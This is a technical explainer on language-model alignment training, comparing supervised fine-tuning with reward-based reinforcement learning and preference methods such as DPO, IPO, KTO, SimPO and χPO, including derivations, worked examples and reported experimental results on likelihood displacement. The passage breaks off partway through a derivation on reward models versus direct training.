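# When AI alignment should use non-differentiable rewards instead of supervised targets

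## What is the difference between a supervised target and a sampled reward?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous amount of writing, after which it can continue almost any passage but has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or truthfully. Engineers use "alignment" to mean the further training that brings the model's answers closer to what people want. One way to align a model is to collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. Another is to let the model write its own answers, have a person or a program score them, and make the high-scoring ones more likely. A third is to train the model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse.

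To train a model by imitation, the developer has to supply an answer, whereas training it on scores only requires being able to judge one. Ordinary calculus shows how to adjust a model so that it imitates an example better, but it doesn't directly show how to adjust the model so that its own answers score higher. Developers usually use reinforcement learning (RL) for that.

### Tokens, policies and the supervised loss

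The text a user types is the prompt, written x. The model's answer, y, is a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of text about the size of a word or part of one. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on training language models after pretraining, describes generation as a loop: the network predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and repeating this produces a complete answer. At each step the network computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each by their total, which turns them into probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is then a product over its tokens, as *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) writes it out:

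$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before position t. A model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy, a term from RL. Products of many probabilities quickly become tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.9 has a probability of about 0.00003 and a log-probability of about −10.5.

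Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises the following loss over a dataset D of prompts with example answers, where the symbol E means an average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of every token in the example, given the example's own earlier tokens. The example answer is the supervised target, and it supplies the right next token at each position. The loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so training software can compute its gradient (the list of slopes showing how the loss responds to each parameter) by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the network. During this process, the model only assigns probabilities to text that somebody else wrote and generates nothing itself.

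### The reward objective

With a sampled reward, the model generates the answer and something outside the model returns a number, r(x, y). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the usual sources: a model of human preferences, a unit test (a small program that checks whether code works), a mathematical verifier, or a rule. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, whereas RL provides feedback on how useful or correct the model's own answer was.

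Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case. People compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and that network then scores answers in their place. The objective, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in slightly different notation, is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

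The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before RL began. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref, and β sets the weight of this penalty. Developers include the penalty because the policy starts out as a capable model that they don't want to damage, and because the reward model is only a proxy for what people think. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which leaves the optimiser less freedom to increase the reward model's score.

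The two objectives differ in the subscripts of their averages, which show where the answers come from. In SFT, the answers come from D, which stays fixed as θ changes. In RLHF, they come from π_θ itself, so changing the parameters changes how often the model produces a particular answer but not that answer's score.

### Why the reward gives no gradient

Backpropagation requires every step from the parameters to the objective to be differentiable. With a sampled reward, two of those steps may not be.

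The scorer may have no derivative. For example, we can't differentiate a person's choice between two answers. We also can't differentiate a unit test, because it only passes or fails, and the characters of the program it tests can't be changed by small fractions to improve the result slightly.

Sampling also breaks the chain of derivatives from the score back to the policy, even if the scorer is smooth. A reward model is a neural network, so software can differentiate its score with respect to its inputs, but those inputs are tokens that the policy drew at random. Suppose a training step raises the probability of the token "yes" from 0.60 to 0.61. With the same random draw, the model nearly always produces the same token as before, and the score does not change. Occasionally it produces a different token, and the score jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at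 the jumps, so training can't use it to tell which way to adjust the policy.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this that, for tasks with right and wrong answers, people use RL to work around non-differentiable sampling, not because expected reward is the better objective. This conclusion applies less directly to preferences, where no single answer is right and scores vary by degree.

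The workaround rests on the fact that the average score is smooth even though the score of a single draw is not. The average is a sum over possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, and the probabilities vary smoothly with θ. Leaving the KL term aside and fixing one prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$=\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

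The first line holds because r does not depend on θ. The second follows from the chain rule, which makes the gradient of log π equal to the gradient of π divided by π, and from the definition of an average. This is the score-function gradient. The REINFORCE algorithm, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates it from samples. Lambert gives the same derivation for longer sequences of actions.

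In the last expression, r is a plain number that the method never differentiates, so the same method works whether r comes from a person, a compiler or a neural network. The other factor is the gradient that SFT would use if the sampled answer were a training example. A REINFORCE step is therefore an SFT step on the model's own answer, multiplied by that answer's score. In practice, trainers first subtract a typical score, called the baseline, from the answer's score, which reduces noise in the gradient without changing its average.

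### Two replies

Suppose a user shows a model a business plan with a serious flaw. The model can give an honest reply that points out the flaw, which scores 1, or a flattering reply that praises the plan, which scores 0. It gives the honest reply with probability p = 0.2 and the flattering one with probability 0.8. We treat each reply as a single choice with its own logit.

If a model gives the honest reply with probability p = 0.2 and a developer uses that reply as a supervised target, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, or 0.8. With a sampled reward that scores the honest reply 1 and any other reply 0, the expected score is p, and its gradient with respect to the same logit is p(1 − p), or 0.16. The average update is smaller because only one draw in five is honest and produces an update of 0.8, while the other four score 0 and produce no update. The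 expected policy gradient is therefore the supervised gradient multiplied by the model's current probability of giving the honest reply.

| Probability of the honest reply | SFT gradient | Expected policy gradient | Chance that 8 samples include an honest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.8% |

The choice of method hardly matters when the model is already mostly honest. But when the probability of an honest reply is 0.001, the SFT gradient is a thousand times larger than the policy gradient. The SFT gradient is near its maximum because the training data supplies the honest reply, so the model doesn't have to sample it. The policy gradient provides almost no signal because a batch of eight samples will usually contain eight flattering replies, all with the same score.

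The SFT gradient is just as strong, though, when the unlikely target is bad, such as a careless example or a confident statement of something the model has no grounds to believe. A policy gradient has little effect on behaviour the model almost never shows, so the model misses some improvements but is also protected from some scoring mistakes.

The factor of p applies beyond this example. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* defines p as the probability of a correct answer to any prompt. The RL gradient is then the gradient of p, and dividing it by p gives the gradient of the log-likelihood. The paper also shows that part of the gap depends on how the samples are averaged. Ordinary REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successful samples and divides by the total number of samples. Dividing by the number of successes instead brings the average closer to the likelihood gradient, and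 more samples bring it closer still. In the two-reply case, this means applying the full SFT gradient whenever at least one sample is honest. With p at 0.001 and 100 samples, that happens about 9.5% of the time, so the average gradient is about 0.095, some 95 times what plain REINFORCE gives but still a tenth of what SFT gives. In the remaining 90% of batches, every sample fails with the same score, so reweighting them can't reveal what the honest reply looks like.

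### Making the sampling smooth

Noise is the standing complaint about score-function gradients, and some researchers have tried to restore ordinary backpropagation instead. The usual device is the Gumbel-softmax relaxation. Adding random noise from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution) to every logit and then picking the largest is an exact way to sample a token. The relaxation replaces "pick the largest" with a softmax:

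$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where ℓ is a logit, g is the noise and τ is a temperature. The output is a blend, perhaps nine parts "yes" to one part "no". The software feeds the matching blend of embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside a network) to the later steps of generation and to the reward model. Every link in the chain is now smooth.

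The gradient is biased because it is computed for a reward on blends of tokens, while the text people read is made of real tokens. Lowering τ brings the blends closer to real tokens, which reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. A common compromise, the straight-through estimator, uses the real token to compute the score but the blend's slope to compute the gradient, so the gradient is still biased.

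*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) applied this method to alignment. It trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The straight-through version reached an average test reward of 0.763, against 0.617 for REINFORCE and 0.510 for PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Its gradients also varied far less, with a standard deviation of 0.003 against 0.050 for REINFORCE. Without the straight-through step, the reward was only 0.590 and the gradients sometimes exploded.

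These numbers show that the idea can work, but they are weak evidence that it beats policy gradients. Training lasted only 250 steps, on continuations of at most 64 tokens. The REINFORCE policy barely moved, ending with a KL divergence from the reference model near zero, while the straight-through policy reached 10 to 12. Some of the difference in reward may simply reflect how far each policy moved from the reference model. The temperature was meant to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 but had only reached about 1.8 when training stopped, so the experiment provides little evidence about the low-bias end of the range. More training also wouldn't make the method work with unit tests or human judges, because the relaxation only makes the sampling step differentiable and still needs a reward model that accepts blended tokens and shares the policy's vocabulary.

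Related work has mostly been limited to special settings. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (2025) used the same relaxation to train a speech synthesiser against a network that predicts the text from speech tokens. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) used it for models that reason in blended tokens from the start, but still within an RL algorithm with verifiable rewards.

Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, changed the generator instead. Their model starts from random noise, refines the embeddings of a whole answer over several steps, and converts them into tokens only at the end, so sampling blocks the gradient only at that last step. They trained a critic, a network that predicts from half-finished embeddings whether the final answer will pass a check, and backpropagated through its prediction. This avoids both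 the sampling step and the non-differentiable checker, but it relies on the critic's accuracy. On the arithmetic puzzle Game24, accuracy rose from 44.0% to 58.2%, whereas a REINFORCE variant on the same model reached 47.4%. The model has only 105 million parameters, and on two of the four tasks an ordinary GPT-2 of similar size, trained with policy gradients, still did better. The score-function gradient remains the usual method for the token-by-token models that people use as assistants.

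### On-policy and off-policy data

In both RLHF and the relaxations, the current model generates the answers it learns from. Answers generated by the model in training, at or near its current state, are on-policy data. Off-policy data come from human writers, a different model, or a much earlier version of the same model. The REINFORCE derivation needs on-policy data because it averages over answers from π_θ. SFT can use off-policy data, and usually does.

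Training data can be on-policy to varying degrees. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this by training one copy of a model on answers generated by another, which receives the updated parameters every s steps. At s = 1, the data are fully on-policy. If the generator is never updated, s is infinite and the data grow staler with every step. The experiments also used s = 5, 10 and 100. They varied s for DPO, a loss on pairs of better and worse answers that works with data from any source, but kept the policy-gradient method at s = 1 because its behaviour on stale data has no clear theoretical basis.

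Where the answers come from and how training uses them are separate choices. A developer can sample answers from the current model, discard the bad ones and run plain SFT on the rest, which combines on-policy data with a supervised loss. When a comparison changes both the data source and the loss, researchers can't tell which caused the result, and they can easily credit "RL" with an effect of the sampling.

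### Two directions of KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[\log P(y) - \log Q(y)\big]$$

KL(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. It is called the forward KL when P is the target distribution and Q is the policy, and the reverse KL when they are swapped.

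Suppose a target splits evenly between two good phrasings of a reply, and a policy gives the first a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.001. The forward KL is about 2.76, and it grows without limit as the second phrasing's probability goes to zero. The reverse KL is about 0.69 and can hardly get any larger, because the policy almost never produces the second phrasing. The forward KL is called "mass-covering" because it heavily penalises leaving out anything the target contains, and the reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it mainly penalises producing what the target lacks. These labels describe the compromise that results when a policy cannot match its target, since both divergences are zero when the match is exact.

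SFT and RLHF line up with the two directions, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives. The forward KL from the data distribution to the policy equals the SFT loss plus a constant that does not depend on θ, so minimising one minimises the other. For RLHF, define a new target by taking the reference model and multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

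where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Writing out the reverse KL from the policy to this target gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\star) = -\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log Z(x)$$

The first two terms are the RLHF objective divided by −β, and the third does not depend on θ, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising this reverse KL.

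In the two-reply example, if the reference model gives the honest reply with probability 0.2, the ideal policy is honest about 40% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. If that probability is 0.001, the figures are 0.3% and about 96%. So with a weak penalty, the objective favours honesty even when the reference model is almost never honest. But reaching the ideal policy from 0.001 is difficult, because the gradient at the start is a thousandth of the supervised one. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the ideal policy does too, for any β.

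The equivalence holds only when training includes the KL penalty to a reference model, and many recent recipes omit it. Lambert names GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, among those trained without it. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set β to zero. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when the score comes from a test than from a reward model, because a policy has fewer ways to exploit a test.

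### The usual order of training

Supervised training nearly always comes before sampled rewards because RL needs a model that already produces something worth rewarding, as the 0.001 row of the table shows. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026), a study of multilingual tool use, runs one pass of SFT before RL for this reason. In the older recipe that Lambert traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), developers pretrained a model, fine-tuned it on roughly 10,000 example answers, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then ran RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then a short RL stage with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) alternated between SFT and RL. It started with SFT on reasoning samples and a long stretch of RL, followed by another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples,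 many of them filtered from the RL model's own output. A final RL stage mixed verifiable rewards with reward models. Several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, start with general SFT. Developers then use more SFT and heavy RL to train separate specialists in different domains, and merge them by training a single student model on its own samples to match the specialists' probabilities.

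## How do DPO and its variants learn from preferences without RL?

RLHF trains a reward model on people's comparisons, then uses that model to train the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the policy on the comparisons directly. Their method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and samples no answers during training. Its loss is a smooth function of the policy's parameters, so ordinary backpropagation can minimise it, as in SFT. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open at the time. People didn't find data and settings that made DPO work until the autumn of 2023, and several open models then made it popular.

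### From comparisons to a loss

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. To learn from such pairs, we need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

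$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to maximize the probability that this formula assigns to the recorded choices.

The other ingredient is the RLHF objective's ideal policy, π_⋆, from the previous section: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and divided by Z(x). This formula is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved it for the score, by taking logarithms and rearranging:

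$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Both scores contain the same β log Z(x), so the subtraction removes it. The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π_⋆ and take the negative log-probability of the recorded choices. Let z_w be the preferred answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and let z_l be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss is then

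$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log z_w - \beta\log z_l\big)\big]$$

This is the loss for training a reward model, but with β times the logarithm of an answer's ratio in place of the reward model's score. That quantity is called the answer's implicit reward, and the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards is called the margin.

The business-plan example from the previous section shows that RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy. The reference model gives the honest reply 20% of the time, and honesty scores 1 point more than flattery. With β = 1, the best RLHF policy is honest about 40% of the time. DPO reaches the same policy if 73% of people prefer the honest reply, because that policy has a margin of 1, and σ(1) is 0.73.

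### What the gradient does

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where w is σ of the rejected answer's implicit reward minus the preferred answer's. The first term in the brackets is the SFT gradient for the preferred answer. The second is the SFT gradient for the rejected answer with its sign reversed, so it pushes that answer down. The weight w is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It shrinks as the margin grows, and it approaches 1 if the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the model could degenerate.

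In the two-reply case, DPO's gradient on the honest reply's logit starts at β/2 whether the model is honest 90% or 0.1% of the time. At 0.1%, where a policy gradient almost vanishes, DPO can still learn because the dataset supplies the honest reply. But like SFT, it pushes just as hard towards an unlikely answer that a careless labeller preferred.

### IPO, KTO and SimPO

If every labeller prefers the honest reply, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows. Training then pushes honesty towards 100% at any β, and the KL penalty that β represents no longer limits the policy. Such unanimity is common because most datasets record only one choice per pair. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which maximises the probability of being preferred instead of a Bradley–Terry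 score. Its loss is the squared difference between the unscaled margin (the margin divided by β) and a fixed target, 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the policy in the example stops at about 97% honest. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that using the same target for every pair strengthens the signal on close comparisons and weakens it on obvious ones. IPO also limits only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so each probability can still move far from its reference value, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes.

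Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained on single answers labelled good or bad, which are cheaper to collect than comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. The method compares an answer's implicit reward with a reference point based on the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. It then passes the difference through σ, so the benefit of raising a good answer's reward or lowering a bad one's levels off. Separate weights for good and bad answers set the degree of loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues split n pairs into 2n labelled answers, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO with up to 90% fewer good answers. They still concluded that no single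 loss is best everywhere.

*SimPO* (2024) addresses a mismatch between DPO's margin and what the model writes. A policy that goes from 20% to 40% honest answers has a positive margin but still flatters 60% of the time. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the policy's average log-probability per token, times β, as the implicit reward. It also requires the preferred answer's reward to exceed the other's by a set amount, γ. *MDPO* (2025) explains the averaging as a way to stop the model from shifting towards longer but worse answers. Training is simpler without the reference model, but the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

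### Answers outside the dataset

DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy in theory, but they can produce different policies in practice because DPO computes its loss only on answers in the dataset. During RL, the policy generates answers that no labeller has seen, and both the reward model's score and the KL penalty apply to them. In DPO, the dataset and β determine how far the policy ends up from the reference model, and training includes no check on which other answers have become likely.

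*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) reports benchmarks that favoured PPO. It also gives a minimal example with three possible answers and one comparison, in which a person preferred y₁ to y₂.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a and b are the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂, the DPO loss here is log(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is at its minimum when b is zero, for any positive a. If a is 0.1, for example, the policy can give the remaining 0.9 to y₃, even though the data contain no information about y₃. The optimal RLHF policy gives y₃ zero probability because the reference model does.

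The example is weaker than it seems because its contrast between DPO and RL depends on the reference model giving y₃ a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. If that probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model trained on the same comparison could happen to score y₃ highly, and RL could then move towards it too. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) rules this solution out by defining the DPO objective to exclude any policy that gives probability to answers to which the reference model gives none. The example also shows only that the loss permits this solution, not that training would reach it. If each answer had its own independent logit, every gradient step would raise the probability of y₁.

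Xu and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on an artificial task with eight prompts and eight possible answers. For one answer that the data did not cover, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model made similar mistakes about unseen answers, but PPO still learned the best policy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the explicit KL penalty. This is better evidence, though it comes from a very small task.

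### How a preferred answer loses probability

DPO can also lower the probability of the preferred answer. Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a log-probability of −10, and training moves them to −12 and −20. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37, yet the preferred answer is now about a seventh as likely as before. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmful if the lost probability goes to worse answers, but not if it goes to answers that mean the same thing.

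They began with a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and with answers of one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but variants such as the lower-case "yes" took its place. The result was worse when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

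This happens because the two answers are similar. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and computes each token's logit as the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose "No" is preferred to "Never", and each word has two coordinates, the first of which measures how negative it is. If "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (2, 1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1), then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 0). Moving the hidden vector by that amount changes the logit of "Never" by −2, of "No" by −1 and of "Yes" by +1. The logit of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", but only because the hidden vector has moved away from negative answers in general.

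For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^{w}_{k},\; \sum_k h^{l}_{k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^{w}_{k} \Big\|^2$$

Here h with the superscript w or l is the model's hidden vector at each position of the preferred or rejected answer, respectively. A higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. To test the measure, the researchers trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. Training on pairs with higher scores lowered the probability of the preferred answers more, while training on pairs with low scores raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

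Their safety experiment shows why this matters for alignment. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, sampled two answers to each request, and trained the models with DPO to prefer refusals. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. After training, the share of training prompts refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Refusals on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never".

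The models generated the responses in these pairs, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure. Using such data may even have contributed, because a model that usually refuses will usually produce two refusals. However, the models were small, and Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement must often be harmless there.

The DPO loss fixes only the margin between preferred and rejected answers, so the probability they lose can move to different outputs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how it can concentrate on outputs the model was already confident in, while answers that were already unlikely fall disproportionately. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four passes over a dataset of summaries. Of the preferred answers that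 lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in every later pass.

### Repairs to the data and the loss

The simplest way to avoid displacement is to choose pairs whose two answers differ more. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that refusals fell again, so the method discards most of the data. Training on human-labeled pairs of clearly different answers from a range of models also avoided displacement.

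Another common fix is to add an SFT loss on the preferred answers. In the same experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more. Huang and colleagues gave a four-answer example in which DPO lowers the probability of every answer in the data, and proved that the SFT term does not solve the underlying problem.

Their fix, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. A one-line code change replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. The extra z penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. χPO also clips extreme margins. If scores range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the ideal policy can multiply an answer's probability by up to about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone, but only by about 11 under χPO.

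The change matters most for answers the reference model rarely gives. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that is honest 20% of the time, χPO's ideal policy is honest about 98% of the time, close to the KL version's 99.9%. If the reference model is honest only 0.1% of the time, the KL version reaches 96% and χPO less than 1%. Staying this close to the reference model is sensible if the high score comes from a reward estimate based on little data. But it also blocks real improvements that the reference model rarely produces, unless the developer chooses a much smaller β.

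In return, χPO comes with a guarantee that depends on coverage. For a policy π, define the coverage coefficient as the average of π/π_ref over π's own answers. A policy that always gives the honest reply has a coefficient of 5 if the reference model gives that reply 20% of the time, and 1,000 if it does so 0.1% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons χPO needs to perform nearly as well as a given policy grows in proportion to that policy's coefficient. The known bounds for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The χPO proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the network can represent the ideal policy. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) obtain the same type of guarantee by training several DPO-like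 policies on separate parts of the data and favouring answers on which the policies agree. Their proof covers only the simplified case where the policy is a table of separate probabilities.

In summarisation tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, χPO and DPO performed about equally well after one pass over the data at the usual β of 0.05, winning 56.5% and 55.8% of comparisons with a baseline. After four passes, χPO's win rate had fallen to 48.0% and DPO's to 38.0%. With β ten times smaller, which weakens the penalty, DPO won only 14.7% after one pass and 0.5% after four, while χPO stayed above 50%. So χPO outperforms DPO mainly when training is long or the penalty is weak.

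Pipano and colleagues explain why χPO should reduce displacement without removing it. They show that the DPO derivation leads to the same loss even if the penalty counts only the answers in the dataset, so the loss doesn't ensure that the penalty applies to any others. For one answer, the KL penalty is proportional to z log z, where z is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This is lowest when z is about 0.37. Over all possible answers this does no harm, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and lowering some raises others. But if the penalty counts only two answers, the policy can reduce it by making both less likely. For χPO, the minimum is at about 0.57, which is closer to 1 but still below it.

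Their alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty proportional to (log z)²/2, which is lowest at exactly 1. They compared the three methods in their summarisation experiment, with GPT-4 judging each trained model against the original:

| Passes over the data | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided the decline, but it hardly improved on the original model, and DPO did slightly better after a single pass. Preferred answers still lost probability, though less than under DPO, and only 4.21% of those that fell in the first pass kept falling. Pipano and colleagues used settings chosen for DPO, so tuning might improve these results. They prove that a penalty must have its minimum at 1 or above to prevent displacement, but not that this is enough. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference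 Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical problem for DPO-style methods.

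## Why would sampling help if it adds no human data?

In theory, RLHF and DPO lead to the same ideal policy when given the same comparisons. But many researchers have found that training a reward model and sampling from the policy gives better answers, even though people supply no extra data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests six possible explanations for this.

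### What a reward model cannot add

Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of replies to business plans. A reward model trained on those pairs can then score a million new replies, but nobody has read them, and every score is a guess based on the original 1,000 comparisons. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes this precise. If someone computes Z from Y alone, perhaps with some added randomness, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does:

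$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here X is what people want, Y is the recorded comparisons, and Z is the reward model or anything produced using it. A reward model usually loses some of the information in the comparisons, and samples from the policy can't restore it. DPO uses the comparisons directly and starts from the same pretrained model, so it seems to have at least as much information as a method that relies on a reward model.

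This argument doesn't cover every sampled reward. A unit test that runs each new program, or a person who reads each new answer, supplies information that was not in the dataset. The inequality also doesn't account for how easily a training algorithm can use the information it has. For example, the starting numbers in a Sudoku fully determine its solution, but finding that solution still takes work.

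### When the two routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, training through a reward model gives the same result as training the policy directly. Every policy defines a reward, which is the log-probability it gives to an answer. The proof assumes that the reward network can represent all the rewards that the policy network defines in this way, and no others. It also leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, H(π), which is larger when the policy spreads its probability more evenly.

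Direct training finds the policy π̂ whose log-probabilities best explain the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Reward-model training searches the same set of functions for the best fit to the same data, so it finds the reward log π̂. The RL stage then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

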